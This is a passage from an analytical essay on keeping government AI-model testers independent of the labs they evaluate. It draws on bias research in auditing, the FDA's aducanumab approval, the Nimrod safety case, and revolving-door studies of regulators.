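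Schoorman's result also suggests that the bias can make a reviewer too strict. Someone who argued for a 5% pass mark and was overruled may read every borderline answer as a failure. Other experiments suggest that people responsible for a failing choice look for information about as fairly as anyone else, but then judge it more favourably. If so, a committed reviewer would still open the test logs but would be biased when deciding what counts as a failure.

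Felt responsibility probably has a real but modest effect, which may depend on details nobody has established. The obvious remedies are uncertain too. One is to separate responsibility for the first decision from responsibility for later ones, and Dunegan, Barton and Duchon (1989) found conditional support for this in a working organisation. Another is to make people answer for their decisions, but FORRT's *Deescalation strategies* records a failed attempt to replicate the finding that this helps.

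### The self-review threat in auditing

Auditors have rules about reviewing their own work. IESBA (2025), the board that writes the international code of ethics for accountants, defines a self-review threat as the risk that an accountant "will not appropriately evaluate" an earlier judgement that the current work relies on, whether the accountant or someone else in the same firm made it. The code treats this threat separately from financial interest, pressure and the excessive sympathy that can come with a long relationship.

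IESBA's *Revisions to the Non-Assurance Services Provisions of the Code* (2021) turned the definition into a test. Before an audit firm sells a client another service, it must ask whether the results could affect the accounts it will audit, and whether its audit team will evaluate or rely on judgements made in providing the service. If both could happen and the client is a "public interest entity", the firm may not provide the service, because IESBA considers no safeguard enough. For other clients, the firm may be able to use staff from outside the audit team, or have someone not involved check the work.

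A jointly written pass mark would fail this test. It becomes part of the developer's safety case, so a reviewer assessing that case would rely on their own earlier judgement that the mark was strict enough. But the rule makes an exception for advice on matters that come up during the audit, which auditors may give even to a public interest entity as long as they don't take over management's decisions. By analogy, a reviewer involved in co-design could tell a lab that its test gives the model too little time, but shouldn't choose the time limit for the lab.

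The analogy with auditing is limited. Auditors can refuse to help write the accounts partly because somebody else has already written the accounting standards. No comparable standard sets how many hacking tasks a model may solve, so if a testing institute refused to discuss the number, the lab might choose it alone. The ban also reflects IESBA's judgement about what people expect of auditors, and isn't evidence of how large the bias is.

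### How a client changes private judgement

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tried to measure bias in auditors. They gave 139 auditors at one of the Big Four accounting firms five cases in which the accounting rules had no clear answer. Half read that the company had hired them as its auditor, and half that they were working for an outside investor. Those assigned to the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those assigned to the investor. Years of experience made no difference.

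The gap is notable because the only difference between the groups was one line in the instructions, and because these auditors had reason to be careful. They had recently left Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after a criminal conviction, and they signed a consent form titled "Auditor independence and bias". But there was no neutral group, so the gap may have arisen because the investor's advisers were too harsh, not because the company's auditors were too lenient.

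The same experiment gives some evidence on anchoring. Half of the auditors decided whether to accept the company's figures before working out the right accounting themselves, and half decided afterwards. If the company's proposal acted as a strong anchor, those who formed their own view first should have approved it less often, but the order made no significant difference. This is mildly discouraging for an institute that hopes to avoid anchoring by having reviewers write down their own pass mark before seeing the lab's, though a sample of this size could have missed a small effect.

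In two further experiments, Moore and colleagues recruited members of the public and added a cash incentive for accuracy. Groups of four played a buyer, a seller and an agent for each, and negotiated the sale of a fictional company. Each agent advised their principal openly, then gave the experimenters a private valuation. Agents earned a $3 bonus if this valuation was within $3 million of an expert panel's figure of $14 million. In the first of these experiments, sellers' agents privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average and buyers' agents at $9.8 million.

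The agents' private figures were strongly correlated (0.63) with the valuations their principals had announced, which is consistent with anchoring. But the agents' figures still differed by side after controlling for the principals' valuations, so anchoring on those valuations can't be the whole explanation. The researchers suggest that people who have argued for one side find that side's arguments easier to recall.

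The agents also greatly underestimated their own bias. Buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their valuation by $0.13 million on average, but their valuations were $4.2 million below the experts'. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) likewise argues that professionals often don't realise how far conflicts of interest have compromised them. A reviewer's sincere claim to be independent is therefore weak evidence that they are.

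Agents' bias did not differ significantly between those who earned a fixed fee, a share of the gains or the chance of future business. It also did not differ significantly between agents who had chatted with their principals and agents who had never met them, although the latter were somewhat less biased. The experiments were small and so were the payments, so they don't show that money and friendship are harmless. They do suggest that paying reviewers with public money and barring them from socializing with the lab's staff would not be enough to prevent bias if reviewers came to see themselves as part of the lab's team.

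### The cost of a public reversal

Sleesman and colleagues complained that researchers had neglected social and structural causes of escalation. *Staying the Course* (Dorison, Umphres and Lerner, 2021) tested one of these causes, the effect of persistence on reputation. Participants read about a chief executive who had finished 90% of a product when a competitor launched a better one. They thought an executive who finished the product anyway had more integrity and goodwill than one who cut the company's losses. In a second experiment, 602 people decided how much money to entrust to a player who had supposedly faced the same choice. They sent 60% of their money to players who had persisted and 47% to players who had given up.

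Observers in this study saw little difference in ability between the two executives, but Umphres (2020) found in other experiments that people who stuck with an earlier investment also seemed more competent. The pattern reversed when there was no earlier investment, so those judging them were not simply rewarding boldness.

An institute that drops a faulty test might face similar consequences, but the comparison is loose. An executive who persists wastes the company's money, whereas a reviewer who does so may put the public at risk. The public would probably forgive a reversal that made it safer. Labs may be less forgiving because they have budgeted around the plan, and an institute that depends on voluntary access has to care about their reaction.

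Letting reviewers change their minds in private may not solve this. In a third experiment by Dorison and colleagues, with 1,589 participants, people were about as likely to persist when nobody would see their choice as when others would. The researchers suggest that people may already have absorbed how others would judge them. They recommend that organisations make it possible to reverse a decision without losing standing. For a testing institute, that means announcing in advance that it expects to revise some of its tests.

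### From students and auditors to technical reviewers

None of these experiments involved someone judging whether a product was safe. Technical reviewers have some advantages over the participants. They can often run a test again, which an auditor valuing an unusual asset can't do, and their colleagues may admire them for finding a flaw. Reviewers also didn't build the product, so they lose less by abandoning a test than an owner loses by abandoning an investment.

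Participants in the experiments spent minutes or hours on their first decision and would never meet the people affected by it, whereas a reviewer may have defended a plan for months to managers and to the lab. The experiments can't show how these differences affect a reviewer's judgment. Real cases of shared authorship, such as the drug aducanumab and the Nimrod aircraft, are closer to a reviewer's work but have no control group.

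The results for auditors are probably the most relevant to safety reviewers, because auditors are also professionals who judge evidence that someone else prepared. These auditors showed bias in cases chosen because they had no clear answer. A safety reviewer would therefore probably show less bias when counting how many tasks a model solved than when deciding whether an unusual partial solution counts or whether a test was hard enough.

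### How a fixed plan also binds the developer

The opposite argument is that reviewers should be committed, because a written pass mark keeps the lab from arguing for a more lenient one after seeing the results. Without a written pass mark, the lab's engineers will find reasons, some of them good, why a disappointing score doesn't matter.

Suppose an unsafe model has a 20% chance of passing under each of four defensible scoring methods. If the parties fix the method in advance, the model passes 20% of the time. If the lab can present whichever result looks best and the reviewer accepts it, the chance rises to $1 - 0.8^4$, or about 59%. Real scoring methods would tend to agree, so the increase would usually be smaller, but it would still favour the lab.

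No experiment seems to have directly compared this danger with that of over-commitment. The available effect sizes suggest, very tentatively, that being on someone's side matters more than having made an earlier choice. The effect of responsibility was 0.41 standard deviations in one replication of Staw's study and about zero in the other. The gap between the private valuations of buyers' and sellers' agents was more than one standard deviation. However, those agents were paid to take sides and had already defended a position in public, so commitment may explain part of their bias.

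If that reading is right, an institute shouldn't avoid agreeing on tests in advance just to keep an open mind. A reviewer with no plan still has a relationship with the lab, and has to make more of the difficult judgements after seeing the results. The institute would do better to agree on a plan that is hard to loosen after the results are in and easy to tighten when someone shows a test is too weak.

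### A pass mark for a test that measures too little

Suppose the reviewer and the lab agree on 50 hacking tasks and decide that the model passes if it solves no more than 20% of them. The model solves 8, or 16%, and passes. The reviewer then learns that the test gave the model only ten minutes per task, while a real attacker could let it run all night. The reviewer picks 20 of the tasks at random and reruns them without the time limit. The model had solved three of these before and now solves seven, or 35%.

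This result is worrying but not conclusive. If the model's true success rate without the limit were 20%, it would solve seven or more of the 20 tasks about 9% of the time. A reviewer who feels responsible for the original test may give that possibility too much weight. A reviewer anchored on the agreed procedure may propose a limit of twenty minutes without asking how long an attacker would wait. The institute may also have already announced that the model passed.

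How hard it is to reverse the decision depends heavily on what the parties wrote in March:

| Wording of the agreement | What reversal requires |
|---|---|
| "A score of 20% or less shows that the model lacks dangerous hacking ability." | The institute must declare its own statement false, and the lab can say it broke the agreement |
| "The lab will add safeguards if the score is above 20%." | The institute never promised approval, but it has to argue from scratch that a passing score is not enough |
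| "A score of 20% or less counts only if more time or better tools would not raise it much. If a rerun of 20 random tasks with more time or better tools solves at least four more than before, the result lapses and the lab repeats the full test." | The institute reports the rerun, and the agreement already says what happens next |

Under the last wording, the rise from three tasks to seven automatically cancels the result. The reviewer doesn't have to admit an error, because the March judgement was explicitly conditional. The institute is also following its stated policy, which should damage trust in it less than abandoning one would. The accountants' code similarly requires accountants to reassess a threat to their independence when they learn something new that might affect it.

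The trigger needs care because luck can set it off. If the extra time made no difference and the model had the same 16% chance on every task, four or more extra solutions would still occur about 6% of the time. A trigger of two extra solutions would cause false alarms about 26% of the time, and the lab could fairly complain about the repeated tests. The lab should know before testing starts who will pay for a repeat and how long it may take.

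Repeating the test would not remove anchoring, because the pass mark would still be 20%. The parties could record why they chose that mark, for example because they believed that a model solving fewer tasks would give little help to a skilled attacker. A later reviewer could then check whether that is still true, instead of asking how far to move from 20%. To keep the lab bound, the agreement could also bar anyone from raising the permitted score after seeing the results.

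## Two cases of shared authorship: the drug aducanumab and the Nimrod aircraft

Two well-documented cases show how shared authorship can go wrong among experts who work on a real product for months or years. Staff at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) spent a year working with the drug company Biogen on data from two abandoned trials of the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab, then had to judge Biogen's application to sell it. In Britain, the Ministry of Defence (MOD) paid BAE Systems to write most of the safety case for the Nimrod, an ageing patrol aircraft. An MOD team wrote the rest and signed off BAE's work. A Nimrod later caught fire in flight, killing 14 people.

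### How the FDA and Biogen came to share the work

Aducanumab, which Biogen sold as Aduhelm, is an antibody that targets amyloid beta, a substance that forms plaques in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Biogen started two large trials in 2015. It stopped both in March 2019 because an independent committee monitoring the data had concluded that they were unlikely to reach their main goal.

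Two months later, at a conference in Philadelphia, Biogen's head of research described findings from the trials to Billy Dunn, who ran the FDA's Office of Neuroscience. Dunn suggested a formal meeting. At that meeting, in June 2019, the FDA and Biogen agreed to analyse the data further in a joint working group. The minutes describe the data as "large but incomplete, complicated, and partially discordant".

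The fullest account of the collaboration is *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022), by the staffs of the House Committees on Oversight and Reform and Energy and Commerce. They counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges in the 12 months from July 2019. They listed 45 working-group meetings that included both Dunn and Biogen's vice president for clinical development, seven meetings without them, and 66 other calls and emails among members of the group. These add up to 118, but the true total is unknown because the FDA had no clear record. Nobody wrote an official record of the 66 smaller contacts. Biogen kept the notes of the working-group meetings and emailed them to the FDA, so the agency depended on the company it was reviewing for a record of their discussions.

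Who took part in the contacts and what happened to people who disagreed matter more than how many contacts there were. Frequent contact with companies isn't damning by itself, because FDA guidance encourages it and a complicated data set takes time to understand.

### What happened to the FDA's statisticians

The two trials had conflicting results. Dunn thought one of them, Study 302, might be "a home run". Statisticians in the FDA's Division of Biometrics I were much less impressed.

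A reviewer who accepts the better of two trials and explains away the other is using a far weaker test than one who requires both to succeed. Suppose a drug does nothing, and each trial has a 2.5% chance of producing a favourable result by luck. Both trials will then succeed with probability $0.025^2$, or about 1 in 1,600, while at least one will succeed with probability $1 - 0.975^2$, or about 1 in 20. The FDA and Biogen's explanation for the less favourable aducanumab trial might still be correct, but they looked for it after they had seen the results.

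In September 2019 a statistical reviewer told colleagues at an internal FDA presentation that the data did not amount to "substantial evidence of effectiveness". The statisticians had been part of the working group, but around October, after they raised their concerns, the group stopped inviting them to its meetings and did not consult them on the final details of the statistical models. The group continued for about nine more months, until Biogen submitted its application in July 2020.

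The most serious failing in the episode was probably that the group continued without the FDA staff whose job was to test the analysis, and who had already done so. This left Biogen working mainly with the part of the FDA that was most hopeful about the drug.

### A briefing document with two authors

The FDA put the application to an advisory committee of outside experts in November 2020. Before such a meeting, the FDA and the company normally write separate briefing documents, so that the experts can compare the company's case with the agency's assessment. For aducanumab, they wrote one together. FDA officials said the agency had done this only nine times before, always for cancer drugs. The cancer office told the FDA's internal reviewers that it would hesitate to use a joint document when FDA staff disagreed.

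The joint document had sections for Biogen's position and for the FDA's response, but FDA staff helped with Biogen's sections and showed the company drafts of the FDA's sections. In October 2020 they asked Biogen to move a paragraph that the FDA had drafted for its own response into the company's section, and the final version includes this change. The experts therefore read at least one of the FDA's arguments as if it were Biogen's.

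The statisticians learned of the joint document when they received a draft two or three days before comments were due. Other staff had been working on it for at least a month. Dunn had decided that the FDA could not resolve the disagreement without postponing the meeting. He reported discussing it with the statisticians' leaders shortly before the deadline, but the director of their division did not recall any such meeting. The neurology staff made several changes in response to the statisticians' comments, but the FDA's later internal review found that the document gave the two views unequal weight and seemed to favour approval.

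None of the advisory committee's 11 members recommended approval, because they did not think it reasonable to treat the one successful trial as the main evidence.

### Approval by a different route

The FDA usually follows its advisers but doesn't have to. Until April 2021, it continued to consider traditional approval, which requires evidence that a drug benefits patients. On 7 April an internal council of FDA experts also gave unfavourable feedback.

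Within three weeks, the FDA had turned to accelerated approval, which allows it to rely on a surrogate, a measurement reasonably likely to predict a benefit. The surrogate here was a reduction in amyloid plaque. Dunn had told the advisory committee in November that the FDA was not using amyloid in this way, and the FDA had written in its 2018 guidance that there was "no sufficiently reliable evidence" for doing so. The FDA asked neither the advisory committee nor the internal council whether accelerated approval was appropriate.

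The director of the Office of Biostatistics dissented at a briefing on 26 April, arguing that the evidence was insufficient for accelerated or any other approval. Five senior officials, including the director of the FDA's drug centre, supported approval, and the agency approved aducanumab on 7 June 2021. Three members of the advisory committee resigned in protest, and one of them called the approval "probably the worst drug approval decision in recent U.S. history".

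Shared authorship can't fully explain this decision. The heads of the FDA's biologics and cancer centres also supported it, so support extended beyond the neuroscience office. The FDA also told the House committees that it had relied on data from three amyloid drugs, including some data that were not available when the advisers met. Among similar drugs, a large trial of lecanemab later reported a clinical benefit in September 2022, but two trials of gantenerumab failed that November. The FDA's theory about plaque was therefore not absurd, but the agency had not put it to the advisers, who were best placed to criticise it.

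The drug's label is better evidence that the FDA had come to share the developer's hopes. The trials had enrolled only people in the early stages of the disease, but in June 2020 the FDA suggested that Biogen draft a label for patients with Alzheimer's disease in general. Some leaders of Biogen's Alzheimer's programme worried that supporting this would damage the company's credibility. Biogen apparently never told the FDA of these worries, and an internal document recorded "NO plan to push back". The FDA defended the broad label by arguing that the drug should bind to amyloid at any stage, and that a narrower label might exclude patients whose disease progressed during treatment. A month after approval, following public criticism, the FDA and Biogen changed the label to recommend starting treatment only in the early stages.

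This looks more like a loss of independence of mind than a company pressuring its regulator, since the FDA proposed a broader claim than some of the company's staff thought wise. But FDA staff may simply have believed in the drug from the beginning.

### The FDA's defence and the end of the drug

The FDA began an internal review in early 2021, after the consumer group Public Citizen complained about the agency's closeness to Biogen. The reviewers finished on 30 May, a week before the approval. They found that the collaboration "exceeded the norm in some respects" but found no evidence of anything inappropriate in the contacts before Biogen applied. In their view, the need for Alzheimer's treatments and the apparent promise of Study 302 justified the extra work.

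The House staff objected that the FDA had agreed to the joint effort before anyone had done the analyses needed to understand the results. This is a strong objection to the argument that Study 302's promise justified the effort, but a weaker one to the argument that medical need did, since the FDA could reasonably have joined in to find out whether the data were worth pursuing.

The internal reviewers were more critical of the briefing document. They concluded that a joint document was "not an appropriate approach in this instance" and recommended using one only when FDA staff agreed about the data. But the review was not very independent. The FDA's Office of Medical Policy conducted it, and at the April briefing, while the review was under way, that office's director had supported approving the drug.

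Fortune (2022) reported that the House committees called the approval process "rife with irregularities". The FDA replied, in a statement to ABC News carried by Good Morning America, that it had based its decision on "our scientific evaluation of the data contained in the application". It added that it had already started making changes in line with the committees' recommendations, which included recording all substantive contacts with companies and setting rules for joint briefing documents.

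By then, several major medical centres had declined to offer the drug, which Biogen had priced at $56,000 a year, and several insurers had declined to cover it. Biogen earned only $3 million from it in 2021. In April 2022 Medicare limited coverage to patients in approved studies, and Biogen withdrew its application to sell the drug in the European Union. The FDA had given the company until August 2029 to complete a trial confirming that the drug helped patients. Biogen abandoned both the drug and the trial in January 2024, so the trial will not settle whether aducanumab works. The drug's poor sales don't prove that it was ineffective.

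### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, Royal Air Force Nimrod XV230 had just refuelled in the air over Afghanistan when its crew received fire and smoke warnings. The aircraft exploded about six minutes later, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably overflowed during the refuelling and ignited on a hot duct in the lower fuselage.

Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, spent two years investigating the loss for the defence secretary and published the results as *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Its executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, calls the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the fire hazard and prevented the accident.

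Three organisations worked on the Nimrod safety case between 2001 and 2005. BAE Systems, the successor to the companies that had built and modified the Nimrod, carried out the first two phases, which included identifying and assessing hazards. An MOD project team managed BAE's work and carried out the third phase. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser.

BAE left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and some were both. One of these was H73, the hazard that destroyed XV230.

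### How BAE obtained the signatures

At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the MOD team and QinetiQ the impression that it had finished the job. According to Haddon-Cave, BAE deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained open or unclassified, many of which had only a vague recommendation for further work. Haddon-Cave wrote in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017) that the sign-off took place "during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon".

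BAE concealed the gaps, as Boeing concealed its simulator test. But unlike the FAA, which had no copy of Boeing's test result, the MOD had BAE's reports and could have found the gaps by reading them carefully. Haddon-Cave found that the MOD team did not do so. The team had put a relatively junior person in charge of the project with too little supervision.

QinetiQ should have been the safeguard against this. It sent someone inadequately briefed to the critical meeting, asked no intelligent questions, and signed off BAE's work without reading any of the reports. The Independent's *10 named and shamed over Nimrod crash* adds that QinetiQ's task manager either signed off the unread reports or approved the decision to do so. QinetiQ had also never clarified its role, and the MOD team had failed to properly appoint an independent safety adviser to audit the case. Anyone who saw QinetiQ's signature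 would reasonably have assumed that a second organisation had checked the analysis, so the signature probably did more harm than having none.

The MOD team then became an author itself when it classified the remaining hazards. It rated H73 "Tolerable", which Haddon-Cave thought it plainly was not. Air Commodore George Baber, who had led the team, told the inquest that it had carried out the hazard analysis with BAE and that someone had made a mistake in the assessment. He said they would not have passed the aircraft as safe to fly if they had known what they learned later. A BBC report of his evidence survives in the forum thread *Nimrod crash in Afghanistan Tech/Info/Discussion (NOT condolences)*.

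People who flew and maintained the aircraft might have noticed the error, but none of the personnel at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrod's home base, took part in the safety case. Haddon-Cave said in the 2017 speech that very few of them knew it existed.

### Thirty years of safe flying

Haddon-Cave thought that the people involved had undermined the whole exercise by assuming the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. This assumption led them to treat the safety case as paperwork.

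A long record of safe flying is evidence of safety, but it does little to rule out the risk of rare disasters. Suppose a serious design flaw gave the fleet a 3% chance each year of losing an aircraft to fire. The fleet would still have about a 40% chance ($0.97^{30}$) of going 30 years without such a loss.

The relevant record was also shorter than 30 years, because the most likely source of the fuel was an overflow from air-to-air refuelling, and the manufacturer had fitted the permanent refuelling system in about 1989. By 2004 the modified aircraft had been flying for about 15 years, and on the same assumption the chance of a clean record over that time is about 63%. The RAF had also begun to use the fleet more heavily in the late 1990s, and the aircraft were getting older. The MOD was relying on experience with an earlier design under easier conditions, much as Boeing relied on pilots'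 responses in earlier 737s.

There had been warnings too. The fleet had a history of fuel leaks, and in November 2004 a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave wrote that the rupture should have been a "wake up call".

Money and staffing also played a part. A 1998 report had warned of a conflict between shrinking resources and growing demands on the Nimrod fleet. The part of the MOD that supported aircraft in service then came under pressure to cut costs by 20% in five years. The review's own account, *XV230 Chapter 13*, says that safety and airworthiness "slipped off the top of the agenda". The MOD team's failure to read BAE's reports may owe as much to these cuts as to its relationship with BAE.

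In *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (2013), a speech to the oil and gas industry, Haddon-Cave also blamed a culture that rewarded conformity over "the asking of awkward questions". The review recommended that the MOD write its own safety cases, with a major role for front-line crews and engineers, and call them "risk cases" so that authors would look for dangers instead of trying to prove that the aircraft was safe. Because this would make the MOD a better-informed author but would not by itself provide an independent reviewer, the review also recommended a separate airworthiness authority.

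### How the three organisations replied

In the Ministry of Defence's *MOD responds to publication of Nimrod review* (2009), the defence secretary, Bob Ainsworth, apologised again to the families. In December 2009 he announced a new military aviation authority and changes to the MOD's relationship with industry, which UK Parliament's *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement* (2009) lists among the main parts of the response. The MOD accepted 80 of the review's 84 recommendations, according to the statement *Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009).

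BAE was more defensive in its first reply, saying that "the cause of the accident will never finally be determined", as quoted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. A day after the review was published, in its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), BAE accepted full responsibility for failings in how it had applied its own procedures and apologised unreservedly. Three weeks later, in *BAE Chairman dismisses Nimrod Review conclusions* (2009), Campaign Against Arms Trade accused BAE's chairman of dismissing the review's conclusions.

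QinetiQ said it would take time to study the report and would learn from it. It then appointed a former High Court judge to oversee its own investigation and propose changes to its advisory work, according to a company announcement copied in the forum thread *Sir Robert Nelson to head independent review for QinetiQ*.

### Who dissented, and what it achieved

The two cases went wrong in nearly opposite ways. FDA staff knew the aducanumab data extremely well but spent too much time with the developer. The MOD team and QinetiQ knew too little about the Nimrod safety case because they had left the thinking to BAE.

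| | Aducanumab | Nimrod |
|---|---|---|
| What reviewer and developer shared | The analysis of the trials and the briefing document | The hazard analysis, which BAE began and the MOD team finished |
| What the reviewers had seen | The trial data, in detail | Presentations of reports that they had not read properly, or at all |
| Who challenged the argument | The FDA's statisticians, its internal council and the outside advisers | Nobody forcefully enough to stop the sign-off |
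| What the challenge achieved | The FDA gave up on traditional approval but granted accelerated approval | H73 stayed in the safety case as "Tolerable" |

The dissent over aducanumab had some effect. Statisticians had their own office and director, so the neuroscience office could leave them out of meetings but couldn't stop them from recording an objection. The unfavourable advice also seems to have ended the attempt at traditional approval. But every objection was advisory, and most of the critics had addressed only whether the drug had a proven benefit. Once the FDA asked whether a reduction in plaque was enough for approval, the director of biostatistics was the only critic with a formal say, and the other senior officials outnumbered the director.

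Neither case shows how much joint work changes people's minds. FDA staff who stayed in the working group favoured the drug, but partly because the group had stopped inviting the critics. The statisticians' experience is some evidence against a strong effect, because they took part for about three months, saw the same data as everyone else and still rejected the argument.

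## Staff movement between AI labs and government testing institutes

A reviewer's career can create ties to a developer even if the two never write a plan together. Many people who can test the most capable AI models learned how at an AI lab, and someone who tests models for a government may reasonably hope to work at a lab later. People call this movement between government and industry the revolving door.

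Favours to a future employer are hard to police because they need no agreement. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, note that a bribe requires an explicit deal, which a whistleblower can expose. An official who hopes for a job only has to notice how companies have treated officials in the past.

### Strict or lenient?

Under the leniency hypothesis, officials are lenient toward companies that might hire them. Under the expertise hypothesis, officials learn their subject thoroughly and regulate strictly, because companies pay for expertise and strict regulation is a way to demonstrate it. Which hypothesis is right probably depends on what the employer wants. A law firm that needs someone who understands how the government builds a case may be impressed by a tough prosecutor, while a firm that mostly wants introductions may prefer someone with friends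 in the agency.

The hope of a job at an AI lab might make government testers better at finding flaws but more lenient about what should follow from them. A tester who finds a way around a model's safeguards shows the skill that the lab's own security team needs. The tester has much less to gain by insisting, against the lab's wishes, that the flaw should delay the launch. This is speculative, but it would mean that a long list of discovered vulnerabilities is weak evidence that testers are independent.

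### Evidence from other regulators

Patent examiners seem to favour firms that later hire them. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, linked about 1.02 million US patent applications to the examiners who decided them and to the firms that later hired some of those examiners. Nearly all of these were law firms. Examiners granted 63% of applications overall. When the firm that filed an application later hired the examiner, the grant rate was 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points higher. The patent office assigns applications more or less at random within each specialist group, so examiners could not simply have picked easy applications from firms they liked.

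An examiner might still have thought well of a firm for honest reasons and joined it for the same reasons. Three other results make this less likely to be the whole explanation:

- Examiners were also more generous, by 4 to 7 percentage points, to other firms in the same ZIP code as their eventual employer, where they may well have been looking for work too.
- The gap averaged 16 points in years of strong private-sector job growth and 7.4 points in weak years.
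- Later patents cited those that examiners had granted to their future employers 21 to 27% less often, which suggests that these patents were of lower quality.

Tabakovic and Wollmann stress that none of this implies explicit deals. An unspoken understanding, or ordinary reluctance to annoy a prospective employer, would produce the same pattern in the data.

Evidence on lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces US securities law, fits the expertise hypothesis better. In *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC’s Enforcement Outcomes?*, deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014) followed 336 of these lawyers through 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. About 31% left for private law firms. Those who joined firms that often defend clients against the SEC had obtained tougher results while in government. Joining a firm at the 75th percentile for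 this kind of work, rather than the median, was associated with 28% higher damages, a 6.8% higher likelihood of criminal proceedings and a 7.4% higher likelihood of charges against the chief executive.

More capable lawyers may win more and get better job offers, although the researchers tried to control for ability. They also found weaker enforcement on some measures among lawyers based in Washington and among those who joined firms with many former SEC staff, so connections may sometimes have mattered more than toughness. The study covers cases only after the SEC has filed them, but an investigator at a watchdog group told The New York Times, in *Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts SEC*, that the group had found contacts between current and former SEC staff long before litigation.

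The patent and SEC findings can both be true. The SEC study mostly measures whether lawyers who later left were tough in general, whereas the patent study compares how an examiner treated one particular firm with how they treated others. Officials could be strict with everyone except their likely next employer. There is some sign of this in the patent data. Apart from grants to future and prospective employers, the departing examiners' grants were cited by later patents 6 to 9% more often than their colleagues' grants.

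Like patent examiners, testers at government institutes may be judging a future employer. There are only a few frontier labs, so the lab whose model a tester is judging is often a plausible place to work next. However, patent examiners largely decide alone, and Tabakovic and Wollmann describe their supervisors' approval as mostly a "rubber stamp". Teams test AI models, which should make it harder for one person's hope of a job to change the result, unless most of the team shares it.

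Data on bank regulators provide weaker evidence for the expertise hypothesis. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, collected the online CVs of 34,064 people who had worked for US banking regulators. More of them moved to the private sector when enforcement was strict, and even more people joined the regulators at such times. If regulators traded leniency for jobs, one would expect fewer moves to the private sector during strict enforcement.

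Lucca and colleagues think this fits "regulatory schooling", in which people learn complicated rules in government and later sell that knowledge. This is a less flattering version of the expertise hypothesis, because these officials benefit from complicated rules whether or not the rules make banks safer. But the study compares enforcement with worker flows across states and years, and doesn't show how any individual regulator treated a future employer. Strict enforcement may also simply make banks want more people who understand regulators.

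The best-known figures on drug reviewers don't support either hypothesis, because they cover the reviewers' later jobs, not their decisions. Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad tracked 55 people who reviewed cancer and blood drugs for the FDA between 2001 and 2010. Of the 26 who left, 15 later worked or consulted for the drug industry, according to KFF Health News' *When Drug Reviewers Leave The FDA, They Often Work For Pharma*. The FDA keeps its denial documents secret, so the sample contained only reviewers named on approvals, and Bien and Prasad could not compare how often different reviewers rejected drugs.

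Joshua Sharfstein, a former senior FDA official, objected that so many people examine each important decision that one reviewer could hardly do something improper unnoticed. His argument is probably right about a doctored analysis, but it is less convincing about a widespread habit of giving companies the benefit of the doubt, because colleagues who share the habit might not notice it.

The patent study would be very difficult to repeat at a testing institute. A researcher would need about 340 decisions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in favourable decisions from 63% to 73% at the usual 5% significance level. AISI had tested 16 models by January 2025, according to TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025). A bias as large as the patent examiners' could therefore go undetected for many years, so a lack of statistical evidence doesn't prove that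 an institute has no such bias.

### Who has moved between labs and institutes

Most of the documented movement at the AI Security Institute (AISI) is from labs into government. AISI lists six leaders on its website, and two of their biographies mention jobs at AI labs. Vice-chair Jade Leung led the governance team at OpenAI, and Pawan Mudigonda, one of the research directors, was a research scientist at Google DeepMind. The other four biographies mention backgrounds in government, technology investment and academia. AISI says its technical staff have experience from "leading industry, academic and nonprofit labs", but it does not say there how many came from AI companies or how many have left to join one.

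TIME reported that AISI had hired well-known researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. This is partly a success for the institute, since governments have often struggled to attract such people. A person's job history also doesn't show how well they do the job. *The Political Sociology of NICE*, a study of the body that assesses the value of medicines for Britain's health service, points out that theories of capture are about institutions, and that a move between industry and government doesn't imply that the person behaved improperly.

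CAISI has had a more turbulent year. Its head of AI safety in mid-2026, Paul Christiano, had led model alignment work at OpenAI, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. In April 2026 the White House removed the center's new director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. Transformer reported that observers attributed the removal partly to the administration's antipathy toward Anthropic. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and Arvind Raman, the head of the center's parent institute, took over temporarily (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). In November the center still had no permanent leader. ABC News mentioned other "departures" without saying how many people left or where they went.

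People have also moved from government to the labs. Elizabeth Kelly, CAISI's first director under its original name, joined Anthropic in 2025 after leaving government. But a few well-known cases aren't enough to tell how common such moves are. Bien and Prasad could count moves at the FDA because approval documents named the reviewers. Testing institutes may have good security reasons not to name their testers, but they could still publish how many join labs each year.

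If the reports about April are right, experience at a lab can also create a political problem, because a government that is quarrelling with the lab may distrust its former employees whatever the quality of their work. Critics more often worry that former employees will be too kind to their old company. Frequent changes of director probably also make it harder for staff to resist pressure, because a temporary director has less authority to defend an unpopular finding.

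The SEC study is somewhat reassuring about people who arrive from industry. In a smaller sample of 195 lawyer-case pairs, deHaan and colleagues found no systematic difference between lawyers who had come from private firms and the rest. However, those lawyers had not helped to build what they were now judging. A former lab researcher might have to assess a safeguard they designed, which would be the kind of self-review threat that auditors worry about.

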